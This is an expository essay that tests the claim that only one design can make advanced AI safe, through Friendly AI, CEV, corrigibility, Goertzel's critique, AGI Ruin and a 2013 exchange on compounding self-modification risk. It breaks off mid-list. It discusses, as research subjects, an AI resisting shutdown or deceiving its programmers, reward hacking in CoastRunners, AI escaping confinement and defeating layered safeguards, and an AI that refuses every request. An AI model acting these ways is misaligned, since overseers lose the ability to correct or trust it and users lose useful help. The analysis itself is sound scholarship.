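# Is There Only One Right Way to Make AI Safe? Testing the Claim and Placing the Burden of Proof

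## The question and the terms it uses

AI safety is the field of research on keeping artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. One long-running dispute in the field is whether there is more than one way to do this. Some writers conclude that only one design, or one class of designs, could make a highly capable AI safe, and critics accuse others of assuming this without saying so. The dispute dates to the early 2000s and the first debates over "Friendly AI". In 2026 it bears on decisions by companies, funders and legislators.

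Suppose two teams each want to build a very capable AI system that can make plans and act on the internet for weeks without help. The first team proposes to work out what the system ought to value and build those values in from the start. The second proposes a system with more modest aims, which its operators can correct or switch off at any time. The first team then tells the second that its plan cannot work in principle. This means that no further testing, money or engineering would make the plan work, which is a stronger claim than that nobody has made it work yet. To judge such a claim, we need to know what several terms mean, beginning with "safe".

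### Safe and aligned

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines a safe AI system as one that avoids unintended harmful outcomes for individuals, environments or institutions, even when its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use are uncertain. Alignment is about whether a system does what somebody wants from it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, defines alignment as creating or modifying AI to meet intended behaviour, goals and values. According to the report, researchers in practice work mostly on behaviour, because scientists still largely don't understand what coherent goals or values today's systems have, if any.

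That definition leaves open what the system should match. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, separates six candidates: instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests and values. These can differ greatly, as when King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and got it, but it was not what he wanted. Gabriel's modern counterpart is a program that developers trained to maximise its score in the racing game CoastRunners. The program circled indefinitely, scoring highly but never finishing the race.

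An AI can be aligned without being safe, or safe without being aligned. An AI that faithfully carries out the wishes of a user who wants to hurt people is aligned with that user and dangerous to everybody else. Harm can also occur when nobody intends it. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) imagines an AI that invented the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, in the year 2000. Given the intentions and knowledge of the time, that system might reasonably have counted as aligned. If Transformers later contributed to severe harm to society, the harm alone would not prove that the system was misaligned. Großmann compares this to negligence law, where a court asks what a person could have known in advance and does not infer fault from a bad outcome.

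Gabriel points out that AI systems could be safe and reliable but still far from what people truly want. A system that refuses every request is the extreme case. *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe* argues for dropping the label "AI safety" if it tempts researchers to replace the hard problem with the far easier one of building something safe but useless. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most cognitive work as well as people.

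Safety engineers have their own reason to separate alignment from safety. They distinguish system requirements, which state what a product should do, from safety requirements, which concern the harm it must avoid. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that AI developers have conflated the two, and so have come to treat a system that meets its intent as a safe one. It is easy to make the same mistake when judging a claim of uniqueness. Evidence that only one design is aligned does not automatically support the claim that only that design is safe.

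### What counts as a design

"Design" is just as ambiguous. In these disputes it can mean the system's goals, its architecture, its training method or the way people check it, depending on what an advocate thinks makes an AI safe.

A *value specification* states the goals, rules or values that an AI is meant to follow. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes one called a constitution. Such documents try to separate acceptable from unacceptable behaviour, which is hard because, for example, some biology laboratory protocols can be used equally well for harmless and harmful experiments.

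An *architecture* is the arrangement of a system's parts. Casper and Mindermann describe one in which an AI agent, a system that plans and acts by itself, must submit its proposed actions to another AI that pursues no goals of its own. The second AI estimates the probability that an action would violate the safety specification and blocks the action if the risk is too high. This arrangement is meant to make the system safe, and the agent may be as capable as before.

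A *training method* is a procedure that shapes how a model behaves. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and training adjusts the model towards the answers they prefer. The model must then generalise from a finite number of judgements to situations those judgements did not cover.

A *method of checking* provides evidence that the finished system is safe. The most demanding example is formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system meets a written specification. Engineers distinguish verification, which checks a system against its specification, from validation, which checks whether the system does what it is needed to do. A system that provably meets a badly chosen specification can still do the wrong thing.

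Every AI system has an architecture, a training method and a specification, which is its developers' idea, written or not, of how it should behave. Two teams can therefore agree on the specification but disagree about the training. They can also use the word "design" differently. If one team means a set of values and the other means a method of proof, the two designs may be compatible, and the dispute over which is right rests on a misunderstanding.

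### Friendly AI, CEV and corrigibility

Three older ideas recur throughout the dispute. The first is "Friendly AI", an early name for an AI designed from the start to be benevolent, given by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) applied the term to systems advanced enough to make real-world plans, and required that their actions benefit people and not harm them. The term was "not intended to imply a particular internal solution"; it referred to outward behaviour that a person would roughly call friendly. Yudkowsky did exclude solutions that depend on the AI having limited intelligence or believing false information, because he thought they would fail in the long term.

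Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) was Yudkowsky's later answer to what such an AI should aim at. Roughly, it should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) explains the idea with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there. The diamond is in box B, so giving him box A would not help him. In Yudkowsky's sense of volition, Fred wants box B.

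CEV extends this reasoning from one fact to all facts, and from Fred to all of humankind. It also includes people's wishes to be better than they are. The AI would act where many people's extrapolated wishes agree, and it would need stronger agreement to steer humanity toward a specific outcome than to prevent a disaster. If humanity's wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt was supposed to fail visibly and safely. CEV is a value specification and does not include a method for making a machine follow it. Arbital's explanatory article *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* therefore presents it as something to do with an extremely advanced AI only for someone already "extremely confident" of being able to align that AI on complicated targets.

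Corrigibility is the property of accepting correction and shutdown by the people in charge. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, list four minimum requirements:

- The system tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least reports that they have broken.
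- It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, including in any new systems it builds.

This is harder to arrange than it looks, because an agent with almost any goal will achieve more of it by staying switched on. Soares and colleagues studied a simple version of the problem, in which an agent has a shutdown button and its designers choose how much it values each outcome. Suppose the agent expects 10 units of value from carrying on with its work. If the designers award it 5 units for shutting down when someone presses the button, it gains by preventing the press, for example by deceiving them. If they award 15, it gains by getting the button pressed, and might do something alarming to make that happen. An award of exactly 10 removes both incentives in this simple case, but it does not meet all the other requirements on the list, such as the one about new systems. None of the proposals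 they examined met all their conditions, and they called the problem "wide-open".

The two teams in the opening example roughly correspond to CEV and corrigibility. The first wants to get the values right, and the second wants to be able to fix them when they turn out wrong. These are positions about design, and the same person can work on both. Yudkowsky, who proposed CEV, also co-wrote the paper on corrigibility.

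### Burden and standard of proof

The remaining terms come from the law. The *burden of proof* is the duty to support a claim before others must accept it or act on it. If a prosecutor accuses a man of stealing a car, the prosecutor has to prove the theft, and the man goes free if neither side presents any evidence. The *standard of proof* is how strong the support has to be. In an English or American criminal trial, it is proof beyond reasonable doubt. If the car's owner sues the same man for its value, the owner carries the burden but only has to show that the theft is more likely than not, so evidence too weak to convict the man may still be enough for the owner to win.

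Both ideas apply to the two teams. The first team claims that the second team's design cannot work, and the second team, if it wants to build, claims that its design is safe. Each claim needs its own support, and failing to establish one does not establish the other. People disagree about who should carry which burden of proof.

Researchers have begun to discuss what standard safety claims should meet. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes to treat these claims as conjectures that must survive severe tests. Unlike ordinary AI research, which shows what a system can do, a safety claim concerns what nobody can make the system do. On this view, the 0.1% of test cases that a system fails are more informative than its 99.9% score, because the claim has to rule out those failures. The proposal calls for severe tests, but someone still has to decide how severe they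 must be.

A recent proposal from Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, leaders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, is likewise clearer about the burden than about the standard. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, may become relative to people, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. A developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards in place before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman tied the first threshold to whether people can still monitor what the models do, but did not say where to set it or who would check.

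### What depends on the answer

If only one design could make advanced AI safe, money spent on the others would be largely wasted, and a law that permitted them would be dangerous. If several could, a law that prescribed one would exclude the others, perhaps including the best. Casper and Mindermann, who hope to inform research funding, divide their priorities among assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling those systems after deployment, and preparing society for failures. They call this defence in depth, which means using several layers of protection.

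Decisions about deployment depend on the same question. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that the company paused access to a model built for long-running tasks after limited internal use revealed new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment evaluations had missed. The company then used those failures to build new evaluations. People who think the underlying design can be made safe will see this as finding and fixing a fault, while people who think the design is wrong in principle will see a patch that cannot make it safe.

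Legislators also face this choice. They can require a result and let the developer choose the method, or they can prescribe the method. Companies already have to fit their practices to such rules. For example, OpenAI (2026) published a framework in May explaining how its practices match California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

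As of December 2026, nobody has shown that any design is safe for systems far beyond human ability. Casper and Mindermann report that formal verification cannot yet give strong assurance about how the most advanced models behave. Scalable oversight, which uses less capable systems to supervise more capable ones or has capable systems debate each other, might not scale to superhuman systems, and the alignment of the supervising AIs is itself unverified. Current safeguards can also fail, as in one large competition that produced more than 60,000 successful attacks on the guardrails of 19 commercial AI systems, although developers have greatly increased the effort an attack takes.

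Companies have responded by pursuing several designs at once. Nearly all developers of the most advanced systems combine safety training with some form of monitoring, and some also inspect their models' internal workings. OpenAI says it will keep working on alignment, monitoring and defensive systems together, and that it wants global standards for deciding when to slow or stop development.

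## Stating the claim precisely and checking who makes it

Taken literally, the claim that only one design can make AI safe is trivially false. If a program is safe, adding a line that multiplies a number by one and discards the result creates a second program that behaves exactly like the first, so it is also safe.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) defines alignment as a property of the function that a program computes, meaning the output it produces for each input. If P is the set of acceptable functions and φₓ is the function that program number x computes, then program x is aligned exactly when φₓ belongs to P. Two programs that compute the same function are therefore both aligned or both misaligned. Every computable function has infinitely many programs that compute it, so if one program is aligned, infinitely many are.

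Engineers would not call these different designs. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, describe a more varied collection. They start with a finite set of models and operations whose alignment somebody has already proved, and combine them in ways that preserve it. This yields endless aligned systems, which need not behave alike. One of their constructions takes any model that always finishes its computation and adds a "judge", a program that decides whether an output is acceptable. If the judge rejects the model's output, the system returns a dummy output that the judge accepts. Somebody still has to write the judge, which Melo and colleagues consider the main difficulty in practice. So they have shown that there are endless aligned systems if someone can define acceptable output, but they have not shown that anyone can define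 it for a powerful AI.

A sensible uniqueness claim must therefore be about a class of designs, and whoever makes it has to say what puts a design in the class. The filtered systems just described all have the same architecture, a model followed by a judge, but their models can be trained in very different ways, so whether they form one class or many depends on whether we sort designs by architecture or by training. The description of the class also can't rely on the word "safe" or a synonym, because "Only an AI that would never harm us is safe" is true but doesn't help anybody decide what to build.

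### Safe and able to do something

An object that does nothing is an easy counterexample even to a claim about classes. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of 43 reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) suggests a sponge to anyone who only wants something that does nothing dangerous. The filter with a judge can become just as useless. Each time it substitutes the dummy output, the user loses whatever the model would have contributed, so a filter that always substitutes it is perfectly safe but worthless.

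The claim therefore has to state what the AI must be able to do, and Yudkowsky's requirement is very demanding. He argues that one developer's weak, safe system protects nobody, because another developer will build a dangerous one within months or a few years. He thinks people need an AI that can perform a "pivotal act", something large enough to prevent anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His example is an AI that burns all the world's GPUs, the chips on which developers train and run AI. He doesn't advocate this, and calls it a mild overestimate of the power required. He uses it to test safety proposals, asking how each would help to align a system that could do such a thing. He reports that many fail because the system would be too weak for the task, or strong enough but no longer easy to align.

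Someone who wants an AI to design medicines under close supervision will apply a much easier test, and more designs will pass it. So two people can agree on every fact about a design and still disagree about whether it counts as a second working design.

The acceptable level of risk and the time available matter in the same way. A full uniqueness claim has this form: of all the designs that could do task T and that people could build by date D, only those in class K keep the risk of catastrophe below level R. Few people who make such claims specify all four terms. A defender who leaves them unspecified can answer any counterexample by raising the required ability or lowering the permitted risk.

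### How strong is the claim?

People also use "only" for claims of different strengths. The weakest claim about what can work is that at most one class of designs does, and possibly none. A stronger claim is that exactly one class works, and a still stronger claim specifies which one. This last claim implies the other two.

The claim that only one workable design is known is different, because it describes the state of research. Another workable design published tomorrow could make it false without changing which AIs are safe. The claim that only one design can be guaranteed safe is also different, since other designs might be safe even if no one can guarantee it.

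The table gives an example of each, along with two claims that people often mistake for uniqueness claims.

| Claim | Example | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| At most one class works | "No more than one kind of powerful AI can be safe, and perhaps none can." | Two different kinds that both work |
| Exactly one class works | "One kind of powerful AI can be safe, but we don't know which." | Two kinds that work, or proof that none can |
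| This named class is the one | "Only an AI that pursues humanity's extrapolated wishes can be safe." | One working rival, or the failure of the named class |
| Only one is known | "Nobody has found any other approach that could work." | A second credible proposal |
| Only one gives a guarantee | "Only mathematical proof can guarantee safety, though an unproved AI might be safe." | Another method that gives a guarantee |
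| Necessary condition | "Every safe AI must let people switch it off." | One safe AI that resists shutdown |
| Small target | "Nearly all the AIs we could build would be dangerous." | Evidence that a large share would be safe |

A necessary condition is something every safe design must have, and many different designs may share it. Every heavier-than-air aircraft needs lift, for example, but gliders, jets and helicopters produce it in different ways. We can reword any necessary condition as a uniqueness claim by putting everything that meets it into one class, so that "every aircraft needs lift" becomes "only the lift-producing class of aircraft can fly". To tell a real uniqueness claim from a reworded condition, we can ask how many design decisions it settles, and requiring lift leaves nearly all of them open.

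Calling safe AI a small target means that safe designs are a small proportion of possible designs, not that they are all of one kind. If one design in a billion is safe and there are a trillion possible designs, a thousand are safe, and those thousand may have little in common.

A speaker can shift between stronger and weaker versions of the claim within a few sentences. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who left Google in 2023 and now warns about AI, told a conference in 2025 that developers should give AI something like a maternal instinct. News-Press NOW quoted him as calling a mother under her baby's control "the only model we have" of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one. This describes a known example from nature, not a design for a machine. In the same report, Hinton called AI that cares for people in this way "the only good outcome", which rules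 out every other class of outcome. Fortune (2025) quoted a milder version, in which the maternal relationship is "a better model" than human control. Babies' influence over their mothers gives some support to the mild version but very little to the strong one, since engineers could create examples that nature may lack. Hinton also said that he did not know how to build such an AI, and ABC17 News reported that Fei-Fei Li, another prominent AI researcher, disagreed with the idea.

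The wording varies just as much among people who favour mathematical proof. The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro claim outright that provably safe systems are the only path to controllable AGI. Self-Aware Systems' *We can build safe systems using mathematical proof* (2013) describes proof as the "best current technique" for guaranteeing safety, which allows for other techniques and for better ones later. *Mathematics for Safe AI* (Dalrymple, 2023), written for the British research funding agency ARIA, suggests only that proofs combined with scientific models of the world "may be the answer". It therefore doesn't show that everybody who works on proofs believes in one right design.

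### Goertzel's charge

The best-known accusation that safety researchers presuppose a single right design is Ben Goertzel's October 2010 essay *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. Goertzel, who was building an open-source AGI system called OpenCog, knew the Singularity Institute (SIAI, later renamed MIRI) well. It had helped fund OpenCog, and he had held the title of Director of Research there and was still an adviser.

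The full text, which IEET (the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies) republished, defines the Scary Idea as follows. If people progress towards advanced AGI without a design for "provably non-dangerous AGI", or something closely analogous, the human race is highly likely to come to an involuntary end. Goertzel had not found a clear argument for this anywhere, although he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on related topics. He therefore put one together himself from four premises:

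- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to humans.
- Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values might soon lose all respect for them.
- Once an AGI reaches a certain level it is fairly likely to improve itself very quickly, in what he called a "hard takeoff", and people would have little hope of stopping it.
- A hard takeoff that does not start from a provably Friendly design will very probably produce an AGI that does not respect people's right to exist.

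Goertzel accepted that the conclusion followed from the premises, but he found only the premise about random minds reasonably plausible. He thought human values were robust because they had changed over time and already took many forms. He considered a hard takeoff possible, but only after an AGI had clearly shown the general intelligence of a very bright human, and he expected AI to reach that level gradually.

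He also doubted that anyone could meet the demand for proof. A proof about a physical machine depends on the laws of physics, which scientists revise, and "friendliness" is too vague to turn into a precise mathematical goal. He suspected that any highly intelligent system with realistic computing power would be somewhat unpredictable. He thought his own theoretical design, GOLEM, might lead to a provably safe AGI, but it needed far too much computation to be practical.

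He instead wanted to build simple AGIs, such as artificial toddlers, game characters and robot butlers, and to study their ethics and thinking by experiment. People could then develop a theory from the results and decide whether to go on, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over everyone.

The claim that Goertzel attributed to SIAI, as he worded it, is mostly a necessary condition with a probability attached, namely that without a proof, disaster is highly likely. He admitted that people rarely made clear what "provably" meant, and "something closely analogous" further widens what would qualify. The consequences he drew from the claim are more exclusive and would leave only one permissible line of research. He wrote that anyone who fully accepted it should not work on practical AGI projects or even publish theories of how to build an AGI, and should spend the time looking for a design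 that is provably good in advance.

Part of Goertzel's evidence came from comments on his blog. He wrote the essay after commenters told him that building an AGI without a proof of Friendliness was equivalent to killing everyone. He described them as influenced by SIAI, but thought the most extreme commenter probably had no direct affiliation with it. To find out what the institute itself held, we have to read what Yudkowsky and his colleagues wrote.

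### What Yudkowsky and MIRI claimed before 2022

Some of it supports Goertzel. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky imagines a person in a wheelchair whose mother is trapped in a burning building. The person has a device that makes any specified outcome happen, and asks it to move the mother far from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. Forbidding explosions doesn't help, because she then falls from a window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky concludes that the only safe genie is one "that shares all your judgment criteria".

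This is a uniqueness claim, and it specifies which class of genie is safe. It restricts the genie's values but not its architecture or training, and it exempts genies that "aren't very powerful or intelligent". In a note added in 2024, Yudkowsky objected to people who cited the essay as proof that he had expected machines to have trouble understanding human values. He wrote that his point was how complex those values are, which matters for what an AI would have to want. The note does not change the essay's claim about the only safe genie.

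A year later, Yudkowsky set out his positions in *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), contrasting a default case with a desired one. In the default case, researchers with shallow insight build an AI that improves itself haphazardly, and its values drift and then freeze forever. In the desired case, researchers with deep insight build a Friendly AI that can modify itself a billion times in a row without changing its values. Strong techniques guarantee each change, though the guarantee covers only how the AI chooses its actions, not what happens in the world as a result. The contrast leaves room for other cases, since a default is what happens if nobody intervenes and a desired case is what someone hopes for, but a reader could easily take these two as the only possibilities.

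Yudkowsky came closer to Goertzel's version in another post the same month, which MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) quotes in a footnote. He described programmers with strong insight into intelligence creating a mind whose changes to itself were provably correct, or at least provably not catastrophic. He called this "the only way I can see" to aim precisely enough to get a Friendly AI. In the table's terms, he knew of only one workable approach.

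The 2013 article tries to correct the impression that MIRI wanted a guarantee. A proof can contain mistakes, as one about a digital signature scheme did, and it can leave out ways of attacking a system, such as measuring a computer's power consumption. Even so, the article sums up MIRI's message about Friendly AI by saying that a system proved correct might work, and "If we don't prove it correct, it definitely won't work." This makes proof a necessary part of checking an AI and rules out every approach that relies on testing alone, including Goertzel's plan to learn from robot butlers. MIRI therefore claimed, in effect, that at most one class of checking methods would work. It left much more open about goals and architecture. A footnote adds that MIRI did not expect to need a formal proof for an entire AGI, and that proofs for a top layer controlling the rest might be enough.

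Yudkowsky sounded less absolute in conversation. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* transcribes an October 2013 meeting in which he and MIRI's Luke Muehlhauser spoke with Holden Karnofsky, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei. Steinhardt doubted that developers had to build safety in from the ground up. He saw a sliding scale, on which more technical safety research would let them add safety later. Yudkowsky said that a technique might exist for turning a powerful system made of arbitrary parts into a Friendly AI, but that this seemed too optimistic and he was not counting on it.

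Yudkowsky was also willing to mix methods. He accepted putting an ordinary statistical learning system inside a Friendly AI if it only formed beliefs about the world, but he was nervous about one that could change the AI's own code or policies. He said that starting from a Friendly architecture gives the builder "freedom of means" in many places. When Steinhardt suggested that he didn't trust statistical guarantees, Yudkowsky replied that he would happily accept one of 99.999%, but didn't believe testing could reach even 90%, because a superintelligence would operate in conditions that no test had covered. Muehlhauser compared the work to sending a robot to Mars, where engineers test some parts, prove properties of others and add spare hardware.

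Goertzel was therefore partly right about these years. Yudkowsky made a uniqueness claim about the values of powerful genies, and MIRI treated proof as indispensable. But neither committed to a single complete design, and in 2013 Yudkowsky treated the most obvious alternative, adding safety to a finished system, as unlikely rather than impossible.

### *AGI Ruin*, point by point

*AGI Ruin* is the natural place to look for a later and stronger claim, since Yudkowsky wrote it to explain why he expected every existing approach to fail. In point −2, a preliminary remark, he says he would accept a powerful AGI that performed its pivotal task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He is not asking for proof, certainty or a perfect match with human values, and he calls himself "cause-agnostic about whatever methodology you used" to meet that standard.

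This shows that he wouldn't reject a safe AI because of how it was built. It doesn't quite show that he thinks several designs could work, because he may be willing to accept any safe design and still believe that only one is possible.

Point −1 is more informative. Yudkowsky writes there that none of the difficulties is about anything being impossible in principle. He thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future with all the simple ideas that work robustly in practice. He compares this to neural networks, which for decades mostly used a fragile component, the sigmoid, before researchers adopted a simpler one, the ReLU, that worked much better. The problem is lethal, in his view, because researchers don't have the textbook and won't get a second chance after a serious failure. So he believes solutions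 exist, but he doesn't say how many. In his comparison, the ReLU is a better component that took a long time to find, not the only possible one.

Point 21 could mislead a hasty reader, because when Yudkowsky says there is "something like a single answer", or a single bucket of answers, he is talking about factual questions, such as what the environment is like and how to find out about it. An AI with false beliefs makes wrong predictions, and training corrects them. But an AI with the wrong goals can still predict the world perfectly well, so nothing pushes it towards the right ones. Yudkowsky writes that there are many "reflectively coherent fixpoints", which are sets of goals that an AI would keep after thinking them over. He therefore denies that all intelligent minds end up with the same values, which critics have accused safety researchers of assuming. The existence of many stable sets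 of goals doesn't show that many are safe, and if most are dangerous, the point supports the small-target claim.

In point 22, Yudkowsky adds that training can find general intelligence because it has a relatively simple core, and that alignment has no comparable core. This seems to conflict with the textbook of simple ideas, but the two are consistent if the textbook contains engineering techniques that people would have to discover and apply, while point 22 is about what training would find by itself. Either way, he doesn't claim that safety follows from one master principle.

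Point 24 is the most relevant to the question because in it he describes two fundamentally different approaches to alignment and judges both unworkable. One is to build an AI that pursues coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) and doesn't accept human attempts to stop it. The other is to build a corrigible AI, which lets people interfere. He rejects CEV because human values are too complicated to get right on the first try, and corrigibility because allowing interference conflicts with what a capable agent needs to do to achieve almost any goal. He compares training an AI to be corrigible to teaching a system that has mastered arithmetic that 222 + 222 = 555 as a special case. The lesson might hold for familiar problems, but it would very probably fail on new ones.

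Yudkowsky calls corrigibility less unworkable than CEV, so by 2022 he did not favour even his own best-known proposal. His objection to CEV is explicitly about the first try, so more time or a second attempt would weaken it. His objection to corrigibility is about how capable agents reason, which a longer deadline would not change. This second objection comes close to saying that corrigibility is impossible in principle, but he writes only that it "looks" unworkable, and point −1 covers the whole list.

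In point 42, Yudkowsky adds that there is no plan and that every candidate has obvious holes. He claims that no known design would work on the first try, at the level of ability he considers necessary and in the time he expects people to have. *AGI Ruin* therefore makes none of the five uniqueness claims. If he had said that no design could ever work, he would have been committed to "at most one", since none is fewer than one. He also concedes, in point 41, that some of his analysis is certainly mistaken.

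### Do they demand proof?

The remaining part of Goertzel's charge is about provable safety. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. On the book's website, their answer to the question "Are you saying we need provably safe AI?" begins with "No."

Yudkowsky and Soares think that proving a superintelligence will be good is probably impossible even in principle, because a proof applies to the real world only if its assumptions about the world are correct. Their example is an attack called rowhammer. Someone might prove from a computer's circuit diagram that a program cannot change a certain memory cell. But real memory chips are imperfect, and an attacker can disturb that cell without writing to it by rapidly changing the cells on either side. Goertzel had made a similar objection to provable safety in 2010. Yudkowsky and Soares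 add that demanding proof would probably not be worthwhile even if developers could provide it, and that they approve of society taking justified risks.

This clearly departs from MIRI's 2013 statement that an unproved system definitely wouldn't work. Proofs about parts of an AI could still be useful, which is consistent with the answer. But anyone who claims that Yudkowsky demands provable safety today has to explain why he and Soares explicitly reject that demand.

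Yudkowsky and Soares are not more optimistic as a result. They compare the present situation to a car heading for a cliff, and say that people who rush ahead with their current knowledge will predictably die. But "all known designs fail" is a different claim from "only one design is right", and it needs different evidence. A single working design would refute Yudkowsky and Soares, but it would be consistent with the claim that only one design is right. To get from their position to that claim, someone would have to produce a design that survives all their objections, and then show that the list of rejected designs included every alternative.

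## Testing an argument that every other design fails

An elimination argument concludes that one design must be right because all the others fail. Similarly, if three people had keys to a safe and two were abroad on the night of the theft, a detective would suspect the third. But the third may be innocent if a fourth key exists, or if the thief broke the lock. An elimination argument about AI can go wrong in the same two ways, because the list of designs may be incomplete or no design may work at all.

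In January 2013 Yudkowsky used an argument of this kind to defend his research programme. He was replying to two writers who shared his worries about AI but thought his institute should also pursue other approaches.

### The 2013 exchange

Joshua Fox and Kaj Sotala (2013), in *Evaluating the feasibility of SI’s plan*, summed up the Singularity Institute's plan as developing a perfect theory of Friendly AI and then using it to build an AI before anyone else built one. They expected other teams to finish first, because a team that uses rough methods and ignores safety has less to do. They therefore wanted imperfect safety measures for imperfect AIs, such as ways of confining an AI while it is still weak.

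They compared the two strategies with rough numbers. If the pure theory has a 10% chance of achieving complete safety, it gives a 10% chance of a good outcome. A looser approach might have a 40% chance of achieving only 40% safety. That gives 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, so they preferred the looser approach. They also thought that people could pursue both at once. The institute's own AI, they thought, would need the rough measures anyway, since its proofs might contain errors and its builders would have to make compromises.

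Fox and Sotala conceded that if the first AGI were certain to improve itself explosively soon after its creation, only a mathematically designed one might stay Friendly, and the pure theory would then be worth pursuing even if it were unlikely to succeed. But they saw no reason for such certainty. They wrote that people who feel 99% sure of something by intuition should treat that as about 70%.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that this was "strawmanning", since nobody at the institute was after perfect safety. He objected mainly to the second 40%. Many people had brought him ideas they thought had a 40% chance of working, and he was sure the true chance was zero. He added that someone content with 40% would never examine a design closely enough to discover this.

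If Yudkowsky was right, the looser approach scores 0.4 × 0, and the 10% strategy wins. With Fox and Sotala's other numbers unchanged, the looser approach wins only if it makes an AI more than 25% safe, because 0.4 × 0.25 is exactly 10%. So their preference could still be right if we are quite pessimistic about the looser approach, but not if we are as pessimistic as Yudkowsky was.

### How small risks compound

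Yudkowsky put the chance near zero because of self-modification. He imagined an AI that rewrites itself a billion times, with each rewrite carrying an independent risk of corrupting the AI's goals. If the risk per rewrite is p and the AI rewrites itself n times, the chance of at least one corruption is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A one-in-a-billion risk of failure per rewrite adds up to a 63% chance of failure over a billion rewrites. At one in a million, failure is practically certain. To keep the total at about 1%, the risk per rewrite has to be around one in a hundred billion, which is far too low to measure by ordinary testing. This is why Yudkowsky wanted exact methods. A computer chip behaves almost deterministically, so he thought an AI might be able to check each rewrite without adding a new risk each time.

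The arithmetic is correct, but it depends on several assumptions about the AI. One is that the risk stays constant. If the AI instead gets better at checking its successors, so that the risk starts at 1% and halves with each rewrite, the total never exceeds 2%, even after a billion rewrites. The arithmetic also assumes that the risks are independent. If the same checking program approves every rewrite, most of the danger is that this one program is flawed, and the total risk does not grow much with the number of rewrites.

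The calculation also treats the first corruption as final, though operators who noticed it might restore an earlier version. Yudkowsky accepted using alarms to decide when to abandon an unsafe design, but he thought correcting the fault and carrying on would be suicidal. That is a judgement about how a powerful AI would behave, and the formula provides no evidence for or against it.

One commenter proposed an AI that cannot rewrite itself, to which the calculation would not apply. Others objected that self-improving rivals would overtake such an AI, and that a clever enough AI could write and run a different program. These are serious objections, but they concern competition and confinement rather than compounding risk. The compounding argument implies that a safe design must not take a new risk of the same size at each of a vast number of steps, and several kinds of design could meet that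 condition.

The commenters also discussed several layers of protection. If two safeguards each fail 10% of the time for unrelated reasons, both fail at once 1% of the time. If they always fail for the same reason, which is called *correlated failure*, both fail at once 10% of the time and the second safeguard adds nothing. One commenter expected an AI smarter than people to find a single weakness that defeats every layer. Another replied that this credited the AI with magical powers. A member of the institute's staff agreed that a complete proof of Friendliness was impossible and expected to need several layers. Yudkowsky regarded such layers as fallbacks, useful mainly for revealing that the core design had failed.

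Another reply pointed out that Fox and Sotala had already conceded that loose methods would be hopeless in an explosion of self-improvement. They disagreed with Yudkowsky about whether such an explosion would quickly follow the first AGI. The compounding argument doesn't settle that disagreement, because it starts from an AI that is already rewriting itself a billion times.

Part of Yudkowsky's case was that he had searched for an alternative and failed to find one. He had to do certain things, he wrote, because "I haven't yet thought of any way not to have to do them." He allowed that he might one day find an easier way, and even that people might be able to add it to an AI not designed for it, though he compared adding it to making Google Maps play chess with its route-finding software.

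### When a failed search counts as evidence

Philosophers of science call the inference from a failed search a no-alternatives argument. *The No Alternatives Argument* (Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger, 2015) works out the conditions under which it is valid. The motivation came from fields such as particle physics, where current experiments cannot test some theories and physicists trust them partly because long searches have found no alternatives.

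One of their examples is the Higgs mechanism, which explains why some elementary particles have mass. From the 1980s, physicists believed that nothing else could account for the data, so they expected the Large Hadron Collider to find evidence of it, which it did in 2012. As Dawid and colleagues note, physicists did not particularly trust any specific model of the Higgs. The physicists' argument was about a class of models that shared a principle, just as a sensible uniqueness claim about AI is about a class of designs.

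The proof uses four variables:

- T: the favoured theory agrees with all observations, past and future.
- F: scientists have searched hard and have not found an alternative.
- Y: the number of alternatives that exist, whether or not anybody has found them. An alternative has to meet the same theoretical requirements, fit the existing data and make different predictions.
- D: the difficulty of finding one. This also covers how clever the scientists are and what resources they have.

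It also needs five assumptions:

- A1: For anyone who already knows Y, learning F does not change the probability of T.
- A2: D and Y are independent.
- A3: More alternatives never make a failed search more likely, and greater difficulty never makes it less likely.
- A4: More alternatives never make T more likely.
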